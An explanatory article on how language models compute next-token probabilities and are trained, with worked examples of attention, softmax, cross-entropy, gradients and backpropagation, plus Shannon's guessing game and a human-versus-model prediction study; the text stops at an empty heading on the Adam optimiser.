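# How neural networks learn language and instructions from data, and how far their training resembles a quiz

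## What a language model is and what it computes

A language model is a computer system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, which consists mostly of questions with known answers ("which piece of text comes next?") and a small correction after each batch of answers. People therefore often compare training to a quiz. How far the comparison holds depends partly on what the network computes to answer each question and what each correction changes.

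The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a low one. In everyday speech, the term means an assistant that holds conversations. On the textbook's narrower, technical definition, the assistant is one use of a predictor, and most of what follows concerns the predictor.

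### A function with adjustable numbers

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, applies a fixed sequence of operations, and outputs numbers. It is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products together with another number called a bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total.

The lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* give an example of a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Its total is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.87. A common choice for the last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, the output here is 0.87. If the bias were −0.5, the total would be −0.13 and the output would be zero.

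Many units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the non-linear step, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Their values determine which function a given arrangement of layers computes. The word "neural" is mostly historical. Jurafsky and Martin trace it to a simplified model of the human neuron from 1943, and add that modern language networks no longer draw on the biology.

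### From words to vectors

A network only adds and multiplies numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains language models with the line "Mary had a little lamb". The first four words are enough to follow the whole computation.

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. "Mary had a little" would typically give four tokens, three of them with the preceding space attached. Common English words mostly remain single tokens. Tokenizers split words in other languages more often, because developers build them from mostly English text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a German title by Einstein whose 12 words become 27 tokens.

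Each token has an index number in the vocabulary, but this number is only a label and doesn't measure anything. The network therefore uses it to look up the token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) stored in a large table. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the larger of the two models, each embedding has 5,120 entries and the vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so the table holds roughly half a billion parameters.

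The entries start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar vectors. In CSET's example, the embedding of "raccoon" would lie closer to that of "rabbit" than to that of "table". Directions can also carry information. For example, the step from "Italy" to "Rome" may resemble the step from "France" to "Paris".

### Attention

The table gives "little" the same vector in every text. This vector alone is a poor basis for prediction, because what follows "little" depends heavily on the words before it. *Transformers (II)*, a set of course slides (O'Connor, 2025), illustrates the general problem with two textbook examples. If the subject of a sentence is "the keys", the verb has to be "are", however many words separate them. And "bank" can mean the side of a river or a financial institution, depending on the neighbouring words.

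The transformer, a network design published in 2017 and used in most large language models since, handles this with a step called attention. At each position in the text, the network computes a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones. For "little", the steps are as follows.

1. The network multiplies the vector at each of the four positions by three tables of parameters. This gives every position three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.
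2. It compares the query of "little" with the keys of "Mary", "had", "a" and "little" itself. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Wollowski (2025), in *Transformers*, describes the dot product as a measure of how similar two vectors are.
3. It turns the four results into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the results after scaling are 2.0, 0.5, 0 and 1.0. The weights are then about 0.58, 0.13, 0.08 and 0.21.
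4. It adds up the four value vectors in those proportions, so that more than half of the sum comes from "Mary".

The network then adds this sum to the vector at "little". That vector now carries information about the phrase as well as the word. In a text predictor, attention can't use later words, because if a position could draw on the next word, it would already contain what it has to predict.

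One layer performs many such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters. The larger Olmo 3 model has 40 sets of queries in every layer. Nobody designs the heads for particular tasks, but some track recognisable grammar. Jurafsky and Martin describe work from 2020 by Manning and colleagues, who found heads that link a direct object to its verb, and others that link a later mention of a person, such as "her", to an earlier one, such as "she". Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers also encode each token's position.

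After attention, the vector at each position passes through the ordinary units described above, and the network again adds the result to what was there. These two steps make up one transformer layer. The larger Olmo 3 model has 64 layers, and the smaller has 32. To save computation, three out of every four layers limit attention to a window of 4,096 tokens, while the rest attend to the entire text so far. Some recent designs go further. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, presents a model that mixes attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running summary from one token to the next.

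### From scores to probabilities

When the last layer has finished, the vector at "little" has to yield a prediction. One more table of parameters converts it into a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 scores in all. These scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax (the same one that produced the attention weights in step 3) turns them into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and the vocabulary has n tokens, the probability of token i is

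pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the total equal to 1. Only the differences between logits matter. If "lamb" scores 5 points higher than "dog" after "Mary had a little", then "lamb" is exp(5), or about 148, times as probable, whatever the two scores are.

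Jurafsky and Martin apply the formula to "So long and thanks for", with the vocabulary reduced to four words. The last two columns show the results of dividing every logit by a number called the temperature before applying the formula.

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
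| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A temperature below 1 stretches the differences and favours the front-runner. A high temperature flattens them until the four words are almost equally likely.

Given "Mary had a little ...", the network outputs a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary, before any word is picked.

### How a predictor writes

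To produce text, a separate and much simpler procedure picks one token from the list and appends it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text. If the procedure picks "lamb", the next input is "Mary had a little lamb", and the next list should give high probabilities to a comma or the start of the next line of the rhyme. This repeats until the procedure picks a special token that marks the end. A reply of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds, and the input to each round includes every token already picked, including any poor choices.

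Always taking the most probable token gives the same output for the same input, but according to Jurafsky and Martin, developers of large models avoid it in practice because the resulting text is generic and often repetitive. They usually sample instead, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities, so that "all" in the table comes up 44% of the time. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens, and although each is very improbable, together they are probable enough to turn up fairly often and spoil a sentence. A temperature somewhat below 1 is a common compromise between plain sampling and always taking the most probable token. Because of sampling, a chatbot can also give two different replies to the same request even though the network hasn't changed.

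The same loop can answer questions. Given "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" and a cue that an answer comes next, a good predictor gives "Charles" a high probability. Once "Charles" is in the text, it gives "Darwin" a high probability. The loop can also carry out tasks. CSET gave an OpenAI model a sentence introducing a Python function that would convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the model continued with working code.

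### Training and use

The description so far assumes that the network's parameters already have suitable values. Training finds those values. A procedure compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, computes a number for how bad the prediction was (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct token would have received a higher probability. During use, which engineers call inference, the network computes probabilities from tokens in the same way, but no comparison or adjustment follows.

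A person can teach a chatbot a new word or a house style in the middle of a conversation, and it will apply the lesson a few lines later. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning and distinguish it sharply from training, because the network's parameters stay the same. The lesson is part of the text that the network receives, so it affects the vectors that the network computes for its next prediction. A new conversation starts without that text, so the lesson is lost unless the developers later use the earlier conversation as training material.

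Developers of assistants use three kinds of training, generally in this order. Pretraining is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, and it produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on example requests paired with good replies, which teaches the model to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and their scores determine how its parameters change. Jurafsky and Martin count four stages because they separate training on people's preferences between two replies from training on problems whose answers a program can check.

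The makers of the best-known commercial models seldom publish exact figures for all this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a fully open model, criticises the many developers who release a model's parameters but not the text and code that produced them. Olmo 3 is one of the exceptions, because its makers released the data, the code and intermediate versions of the parameters along with the finished models. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the larger model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens, or about 170 tokens per parameter. Two much shorter stages of next-token prediction followed, one on selected material such as mathematics and code and one on long documents. The three stages together took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 specialised processors.

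Olmo 3 is a mid-sized model. Jurafsky and Martin say language models range from under a billion parameters to many trillions. The parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much text a model was trained on or how much arithmetic it performs. *Olmo Hybrid* reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 6 trillion. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a network with 16 billion parameters that uses only 2.8 billion of them for any one token.

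## How text becomes questions with known answers

Training requires an enormous number of questions with known answers. Any text can provide them, because a program can look up which token comes next at every point. Researchers call training on these questions self-supervised learning. It resembles two older kinds of learning, which help explain its name.

### Three kinds of learning

To train a program on film reviews with supervised learning, for example, people first read every review and give it a label, positive or negative. The program then predicts a label for each review, and a formula scores the prediction against the one people gave.

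In unsupervised learning, the program gets the reviews without any marks and looks for patterns. It might sort them into groups with similar vocabulary, and one group might be mostly about horror films. There is no answer key to show whether this grouping is right.

In self-supervised learning, the program takes its labels from the reviews themselves. It cuts one off after "The ending was" and uses the reviewer's next word, say "predictable", as the label. The rest works as in supervised learning. The model predicts the label from the words so far, and the program scores the prediction. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, the order of the words supplies the supervision, so nobody has to add anything to the data. People couldn't write the labels by hand at the scale of current models. A person writing one label per second, day and night, would need about 174,000 years to label the pretraining text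 of the larger Olmo 3 model.

Some authors still call this kind of training unsupervised. OpenAI's 2019 paper on its GPT-2 model is titled "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners". In *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning*, a set of lecture slides, McAllester (2017) treats the next word as a label and calls predicting it "mathematically a labeling problem". He says the same of predicting a photograph's colours from its black-and-white version. But he classes both tasks as unsupervised learning, by which he means learning from data that are available in massive amounts, and he adds that this is not a mathematical definition. The disagreement is about the word, since authors who say "supervised" are describing the form of the task, while those who say "unsupervised" mean that no one was paid to write labels.

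The label is always the token the writer used, even if the sentence is false. If a web page gives the wrong year for a battle, that year counts as the correct answer. Jurafsky and Martin point out that nothing in this kind of training can ensure that what a model later writes is true.

### Shannon's guessing game

People were answering such questions long before neural networks could. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon used a guessing game to measure how predictable English is. He chose a passage his subject had never seen and asked the subject to guess the first letter. If the guess was wrong, he gave the correct letter. The subject then guessed the next letter, with the correct text so far written down. A space counted as a letter and there was no punctuation, so every question had 27 possible answers.

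In one passage, which began "The room was not very light", the subject correctly guessed 89 of 129 letters, or 69%. Most mistakes came at the beginning of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In "small", for instance, the subject missed the first two letters and got the other three. In a second version, the subject kept guessing until each letter was right. The subject got 79 of 102 symbols on the first guess and 8 on the second, but needed more than five guesses for another 8.

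Shannon then turned guesses into a measure of information. Suppose someone replaces each letter that the subject guessed correctly with a dash. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could rebuild the passage from the dashes and the remaining letters. A sender therefore doesn't need to transmit letters that the receiver can predict. The information in a text, in bits, is the number of binary digits (zeros and ones) that the most efficient encoding requires. Shannon called the average number of bits per letter the entropy.

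If all 27 symbols were equally likely at every point, each would take about 4.75 bits, but English takes far fewer. A subject who knew the preceding 100 letters guessed the next one correctly on the first try in 80 cases out of 100. Shannon used the frequencies of first, second and later guesses to calculate that the entropy lay between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, and he gave about one bit as his overall estimate. He warned of considerable sampling error, but later estimates are close to his. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) reports about 1.20 bits per letter for Ukrainian and cites a 2019 experiment by Ren and colleagues that found about 1.22 for English. Both experiments ran online, where some participants cheated or lost interest, so more careful measurements would probably give lower values.

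Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, observe that developers now train large language models essentially to get better at Shannon's game. The models predict tokens instead of letters, and they give a probability for every possible answer, whereas Shannon's subjects guessed one letter at a time.

### People against models

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had people and models play the token version. For *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) recruited 60 participants, some from their own laboratory and some from a Facebook group, and paid them 30 dollars an hour. A website showed each participant part of a web text, asked for the most likely next token, then revealed the right one and moved on.

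The participants made 18,530 guesses, and 29% were right. On the same data, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 56% right. (An earlier online post about the experiment gave GPT-3's score as 49%.) Even GPT-Neo-125M, with only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. All of these models are small or old by today's standards. An earlier study by Goldstein and colleagues found a similar gap on a podcast transcript, where a group of 50 people got 28% right and GPT-2 got 36%.

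The score of 29% is lower than the 69% of Shannon's subject, but the questions are harder. Many tokens are whole words, so most questions come at the start of a word, where Shannon's subject made most of the mistakes. Each question also has about 50,000 possible answers instead of 27.

Readers of the original post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, objected that the comparison favours machines. Programs that beat people at Go play against professionals who have trained for years and are the best of a large population, whereas the participants here were not selected for the task and had little practice. One commenter argued that the brain probably predicts language at least as well as the models did, but that people have never learned to use this ability to guess tokens. Another replied that no one had shown this. People may be better than GPT-3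 at mathematics, for example, for reasons unrelated to predicting text.

Seven participants made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored only 26% to 32%. Quick improvement with practice is therefore unlikely, though five hours is very little compared with a professional's training. Unfamiliar token boundaries may also have lowered people's scores. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were complete words, the gap between people and models was much smaller, but this filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. The experiment is good evidence that people without long practice predict web text worse than small models, but how well a specialist could do after years of training is unknown.

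The result is also weak evidence about who writes better. GPT-2 predicted text better than people do but wrote less coherently. A writer needs only one good continuation and can skip the predictor's task of weighing all the plausible ones, including choices such as "big" or "large" that hardly affect the meaning.

### A question at every position

A short passage contains many questions. If each word of "Mary had a little lamb" is one token, the line contains four questions. After "Mary" the label is "had", after "Mary had" it is "a", and so on until "lamb". *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a series of classification problems. The classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the input grows by one token each time.

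The network predicts the answers to all four questions in a single pass. Since attention can't use later words, "a little lamb" has no effect on the prediction after "had". Running the network once on the whole line therefore gives the same predictions as running it separately on four shorter texts, with much less computation.

This is possible because the program has every input in advance. Suppose the network gives the highest probability to "baby" after "Mary had a". The next question still begins with "Mary had a little", because the program always supplies the true earlier text, not the network's predictions. Engineers call this method teacher forcing, and Sun and colleagues cite a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser for it. Shannon did the same in his game, always telling his subject the correct letter before asking for the next.

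When a model writes, it has to continue from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. Next-token training on existing text gives it no practice at this.

The network's parameters change only after it has worked through a whole batch of passages, not after each word. Scheibner and colleagues mention sequences of 4,096 tokens in the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and each sequence holds roughly as many questions. If a batch contained 1,000 sequences, to pick a round number, the network would answer about four million questions before any parameter changed. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the training program averages the losses over the batch and adjusts the parameters to reduce that average.

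### How the score works

The usual loss for next-token prediction is cross-entropy. For a vocabulary of n tokens, it is

L = −(y₁ ln p₁ + y₂ ln p₂ + … + yₙ ln pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gave to token i, ln is the natural logarithm, and yᵢ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for all the others. Every term except one is therefore zero, and the formula reduces to

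L = −ln p(correct token)

A probability of 0.6 on the right token gives a loss of 0.51, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Halving the probability always adds 0.69 to the loss. A probability of exactly zero would make the loss infinite, but softmax can't produce one.

With some invented probabilities, the nursery rhyme comes out like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability given to it | Loss |
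|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | had | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Mary had | a | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Mary had a | little | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Mary had a little | lamb | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The four losses add up to 4.82, an average of about 1.2. The first question is the hardest, because almost any verb can follow a name.

Logarithms are useful here because they turn multiplication into addition. The probability that the network assigns to the whole continuation "had a little lamb" is the product of the four probabilities, 0.0081, and −ln 0.0081 is again 4.82, the sum of the four losses. Reducing the total loss therefore means raising the probability of the text that people wrote.

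The loss on any one question depends only on the probability the network gave to the right answer, so near misses get no credit. If the right answer is "little" and the network gives it 0.6, the loss is 0.51 whether most of the other 0.4 went to "small" or to "carburettor". Over many passages, putting that probability on "small" leads to a lower average loss, because "small" will sometimes be the right answer and "carburettor" almost never will.

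### Why true probabilities cost least

Suppose that "lamb" follows "Mary had a little" 70% of the time in the training text, and "dog" 30% of the time. A network could assign nearly all the probability to "lamb", the better guess. The table shows the average penalty for different answers.

| Probability for "lamb" | Probability for "dog" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
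| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The overconfident answer in the last row has a loss of only 0.01 when "lamb" comes next but 4.61 when "dog" does, so its average loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 4.61 = 1.39. The true proportions give losses of 0.36 and 1.20, which average 0.61 with the same weights.

The average loss is lowest when the network gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If q is the probability given to "lamb", the average loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at the curve's lowest point, q = 0.7. Matching the proportions also gives the lowest loss for any other proportions and any number of tokens. Counting correct first guesses would not favor 0.7 over 0.99, because a network that gave "lamb" either probability would be right 70% of the time.

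Shlegeris and colleagues used the same property to get probabilities from people. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities, so in a second game 54 participants saw two tokens at a time, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2. They rated how likely the first token was to be the real one, choosing from 11 values between 1% and 99%. They earned points by a logarithmic rule, adjusted so that their best strategy was to state what they would believe without knowing that GPT-2 had produced the other token. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated that people do worse than the smallest version of GPT-2 by this measure too. But some participants found the scoring hard to follow, and a logarithmic score heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Part of the gap may therefore reflect people's difficulty in stating probabilities rather than a poorer knowledge of English.

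### Perplexity and the best possible score

Researchers often convert the average loss into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of that loss. Lower perplexity is better, and 1 would be perfect. For the nursery rhyme, the average loss of 1.2 gives a perplexity of about 3.3, which means the network was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 3.3 equally likely tokens. A network that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.5 and a perplexity of 100,000.

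Perplexity can reflect improvements that mostly don't show up in the share of correct first guesses. Shlegeris and colleagues compared GPT-Neo-125M with GPT-J, which has nearly 50 times as many parameters, on passages from the text collection used to train both. The share of correct first guesses rose from 48% to 58%, while perplexity fell by more than half, from about 23 to about 10.

Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing the perplexities of models with different tokenizers. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces produces fewer but harder questions, so its perplexity will be higher even if the model predicts the text equally well. Converting the loss to bits per character avoids this problem. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 Reddit stories and measured an average loss of 2.56 per token,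 a perplexity of about 13. Dividing 2.56 by ln 2 gives 3.7 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, the range Zhong and colleagues assume, this is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. Shannon's 1951 estimate, based on human guesses, was about one bit per character.

No model can reach a perplexity of 1 on ordinary text. In the example of the lamb and the dog, the average loss can't fall below 0.61, because the four earlier words don't determine the fifth. This minimum is the entropy of the choice, in Shannon's sense. Most sentences leave their writers a similar choice. After "She opened the door and saw", dozens of continuations are reasonable, and the loss depends on which one the writer picked. More training can bring a network's probabilities closer to the true proportions, but some uncertainty remains even when they match.

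No one knows exactly where this floor lies for English. A model's average loss on new text is an upper bound on the entropy, because imperfect probabilities can only raise the loss. The floor also depends on how much earlier text the model has. "Mary had a little" leaves less doubt about the next word in a book of nursery rhymes than on an unknown web page. According to Scheibner and colleagues, Shannon took his results to mean that the entropy levels off after about 100 letters. They tested four language models on web text and found that the loss per character kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters of earlier text, as far as they could measure. As the earlier text grew longer, a larger share of tokens became almost completely predictable.

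An older conjecture holds that the uncertainty per character eventually falls to zero in a long enough text. Scheibner and colleagues consider their results compatible with this, although the decline is much slower than earlier data had suggested. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, and the models' loss on them seemed to level off. The researchers could not tell whether that comes from poetry itself or from how much of it was in the models' training data.

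The floor applies to text that is new to the network. A network can memorise a passage that appears often enough in its training data, and its loss on that passage can then fall almost to zero. Developers therefore test how well a model predicts language by measuring its perplexity on text they kept out of the training data.

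## How a wrong prediction changes the network

The loss for a batch is one number, while a large network has billions of parameters. To improve the network's predictions, the training program has to work out which parameters to raise, which to lower, and by how much.

It gets this information from the gradient, a list with one entry for every parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly and all the others stayed the same. If the entry is 3, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003. If the entry is −3, the same rise lowers the loss by about 0.003. Gradient descent moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss:

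new value = old value − learning rate × gradient entry

The learning rate is a small positive number that the developers choose. The optimiser is the part of the training program that applies this rule or a more complex one. After each update, the program takes a new batch and computes the predictions, loss and gradient again.

Ideally, the gradient would cover the whole training text, but computing it once would take about as long as an entire training run. The gradient over a batch is a usable estimate and takes much less time to compute. Gradient descent with such estimates is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

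### Predicted probability minus correct answer

The calculation of the gradient starts at the logits, the network's raw scores. Writing out the loss, −ln p(correct token), with the softmax formula gives

L = −z_c + ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where z_c is the logit of the correct token. If the logit zᵢ rises slightly, the second term rises at the rate exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum in the brackets, which is exactly pᵢ, the probability of token i. The first term contributes −1 if token i is the correct one and nothing otherwise. The gradient entry for each logit, which mathematicians write as ∂L/∂zᵢ, is therefore

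∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. In words, it is the predicted probability minus the correct answer.

Only the correct token has a negative entry, so its logit should rise. Every other logit should fall in proportion to the probability the network gave its token. The entries always add up to zero. They are all close to zero if the network already gave the correct token a probability of 0.99, so easy questions hardly change the network.

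### A complete update

Suppose a network has processed "Mary had a little" and its vocabulary has only three words: "lamb", "dog" and "car". Its last hidden vector is (1, 0.5), and its output table holds two weights for each word: (1, 0) for "lamb", (2, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "car". For each word, the network multiplies the weights by the matching numbers in the vector and adds the results. This gives the scores, or logits, 1, 2 and 0, which softmax turns into the probabilities 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. The correct answer is "lamb", so the loss is −ln 0.245 = 1.41.

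The gradients for the logits are 0.245 − 1 = −0.755 for "lamb", 0.665 for "dog" and 0.090 for "car". Each output weight affects its logit in proportion to the hidden vector entry it multiplies, so the gradient for the two weights of "lamb" is −0.755 × (1, 0.5) = (−0.755, −0.378). With a learning rate of 0.8, these weights change by (+0.604, +0.302). The same calculation for "dog" and "car" gives the following results.

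| Word | Prediction minus answer | Old weights | New weights | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamb | −0.755 | (1, 0) | (1.604, 0.302) | 0.245 | 0.551 |
| dog | 0.665 | (2, 0) | (1.468, −0.266) | 0.665 | 0.362 |
| car | 0.090 | (0, 0) | (−0.072, −0.036) | 0.090 | 0.087 |

All six weights changed. The first weight of each word changed twice as much as the second, because the hidden vector's first entry is twice its second. The loss fell from 1.41 to 0.60.

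The logit of "dog" fell by 0.665 and that of "car" by only 0.090, because the network had given "dog" more than seven times the probability. Both answers were wrong, and only their probabilities determined the size of the corrections. The calculation did not take into account that a dog is a more sensible thing for Mary to have than a car.

In a real network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, training on a single prediction adjusts the output weights for all of them, though most of these weights change very little.

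### Backpropagation

Earlier layers produced the hidden vector (1, 0.5), so their parameters also contributed to the mistake. Backpropagation computes the gradient entries for these parameters by working backwards from the loss.

Backpropagation relies on the chain rule of calculus, which means that rates of change multiply along a path from one quantity to another. The researcher Andrej Karpathy gives an everyday example in *microgpt* (2026). If a bicycle moves at four times walking speed and a car at double the bicycle's speed, the car moves at 2 × 4 = 8 times walking speed. Where several paths lead from a parameter to the loss, their contributions add up.

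Suppose the example is a two-layer network, in which two ReLU units produced the hidden vector from the inputs 2 and 1. The first unit has weights 0.5 and 0, so it outputs 1. The second has weights 0 and 0.5, so it outputs 0.5. The backward pass starts from the old output weights and goes as follows.

1. The entries for the three logits are −0.755, 0.665 and 0.090, as before.
2. Raising the output of the first hidden unit would raise the three logits at the rates 1, 2 and 0, which are the output weights that multiply it. The loss would therefore change at the rate −0.755 × 1 + 0.665 × 2 + 0.090 × 0 = 0.575. For the second hidden unit, all three output weights are zero, so the rate is zero.
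3. ReLU leaves positive totals unchanged, so the rate for the first unit's total is also 0.575. If the total had been negative, ReLU would have blocked any small change, and the rate would be zero.
4. Each weight affects the total in proportion to its input. The entries for the first unit's weights are therefore 0.575 × 2 = 1.15 and 0.575 × 1 = 0.575.

Both entries are positive, so gradient descent lowers the weights and weakens the first hidden unit. This makes sense because the unit supports "dog" twice as strongly as "lamb".

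In a deeper network, steps 2 to 4 repeat for each layer until the calculation reaches the embeddings. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a passage, so the gradient for each of those parameters is a sum over all the positions.

One backward pass is enough for all the parameters because their calculations have most steps in common. The figure 0.575 summarises everything that happens between the first hidden unit and the loss, so we can use it for both of the unit's weights, and could use it for 5,000. If there were a layer below, we would also use it there.

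Without backpropagation, a program could still find the gradient by nudging each parameter in turn, rerunning the network, and noting how the loss changed. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that would take 32 billion extra runs for each update, one per parameter. Backpropagation replaces them with a single backward pass. Kingma and Ba (2014) point out in *Adam* that this takes computation of the same order as computing the loss itself. It also takes extra memory, because the backward pass needs the outputs of the units in every layer, which the program has to keep from the forward pass.

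### The 1986 paper and its predecessors

The short *Nature* paper *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation popular. It described the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight changes much as above. It also showed how the procedure could train hidden units, for which nobody specifies a correct output.

One task was to complete statements about two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given "Colin" and "has aunt", the network had to name Colin's aunts. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it with 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 possible statements. It then completed the other four correctly, though four is a very small test. One hidden unit had learned to distinguish English people from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input didn't contain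 any of this information explicitly, since each person was just a separate input unit.

The paper measured loss as squared error, the squared difference between actual and desired outputs. The correction at an output unit was again the output minus the answer, but multiplied by the slope of the unit's response curve. That slope is almost zero when the unit is near its highest or lowest value, so a confident mistake could produce a very weak correction. With softmax and cross-entropy, the slope cancels out, so the most confident mistakes produce the strongest corrections.

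Rumelhart and colleagues noted that gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small change increases the loss, even though a better solution exists elsewhere. In their experience, this seldom did much harm. They also wrote that the procedure in its existing form was not a plausible model of how brains learn.

Others had found the method before them. In their paper, they credit David Parker and Yann Le Cun with discovering variants independently, but they leave out older work. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022) traces a precursor to Henry Kelley's work on control theory in 1960 and the general method to Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970. According to Schmidhuber, Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in 1982, extending ideas from his 1974 thesis. Shun-Ichi Amari had already suggested training many-layered networks by stochastic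 gradient descent in 1967.

Schmidhuber is a party to a long dispute over credit in this field, and others weigh the same facts differently. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* grants Linnainmaa "priority but no paternity", because he described the method in an unpublished master's thesis in Finnish that had no influence on neural network research. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's reply to Schmidhuber, in which Hinton wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said Rumelhart had found it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the three of them had not known the history. Hinton did claim credit for clearly demonstrating that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations.

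### Why the steps are small

The learning rate of 0.8 worked well in the example because only the output table changed. Each gradient entry measures the effect of changing one parameter while all the others stay fixed, but in training they all change at once.

With a learning rate of 0.08, updating only the output table raises the probability of "lamb" from 0.245 to 0.27. Updating both layers raises it to 0.30, so the two changes reinforce each other. At 0.8, updating both layers raises it to only 0.39, compared with 0.55 for the output table alone. The larger update overshoots at the first hidden unit, whose total falls to −1.3, so ReLU sets its output to zero. ReLU also blocks the backward pass through that unit, so this passage can no longer correct its weights.

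A large step can also damage other predictions, since every passage uses the same parameters. Suppose that "She walked her" produces the hidden vector (1, 0.2), which is close to that of the nursery rhyme. The update in the table would then also raise the logit of "lamb" by 0.66 and lower that of "dog" by 0.59 for this passage, even though "dog" is the more plausible next word.

Averaging over many passages reduces this problem. If "lamb" follows "Mary had a little" in seven passages of a batch and "dog" in three, and the hidden vector is the same in all ten, the average gradient entries for the logits are 0.245 − 0.7 = −0.455 for "lamb", 0.665 − 0.3 = 0.365 for "dog" and 0.090 for "car". These entries reach zero only when the predicted probabilities match the proportions in the text. Averaging also reduces the random error in the gradient, typically by a factor of ten when there are 100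 times as many independent passages.

When the learning rate is too large, predictions can swing between extremes during training. If the rate were 8 and only the output table changed, the first update would raise the probability of "lamb" to more than 0.999. If the next passage continued with "dog", the loss would be 13.2, and the second update would lower the probability of "lamb" to about 0.001, so both predictions would be far from 0.7.

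If the learning rate is too high, the loss can also grow without limit. For example, a network with one parameter w might have the loss w², whose gradient is 2w. Starting from w = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards the minimum at zero. A learning rate of 1.1 gives −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73. Each step goes in the right direction but overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than the last. A very small learning rate avoids these problems but needs many more updates, each of which takes computing time.

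### What Adam adds

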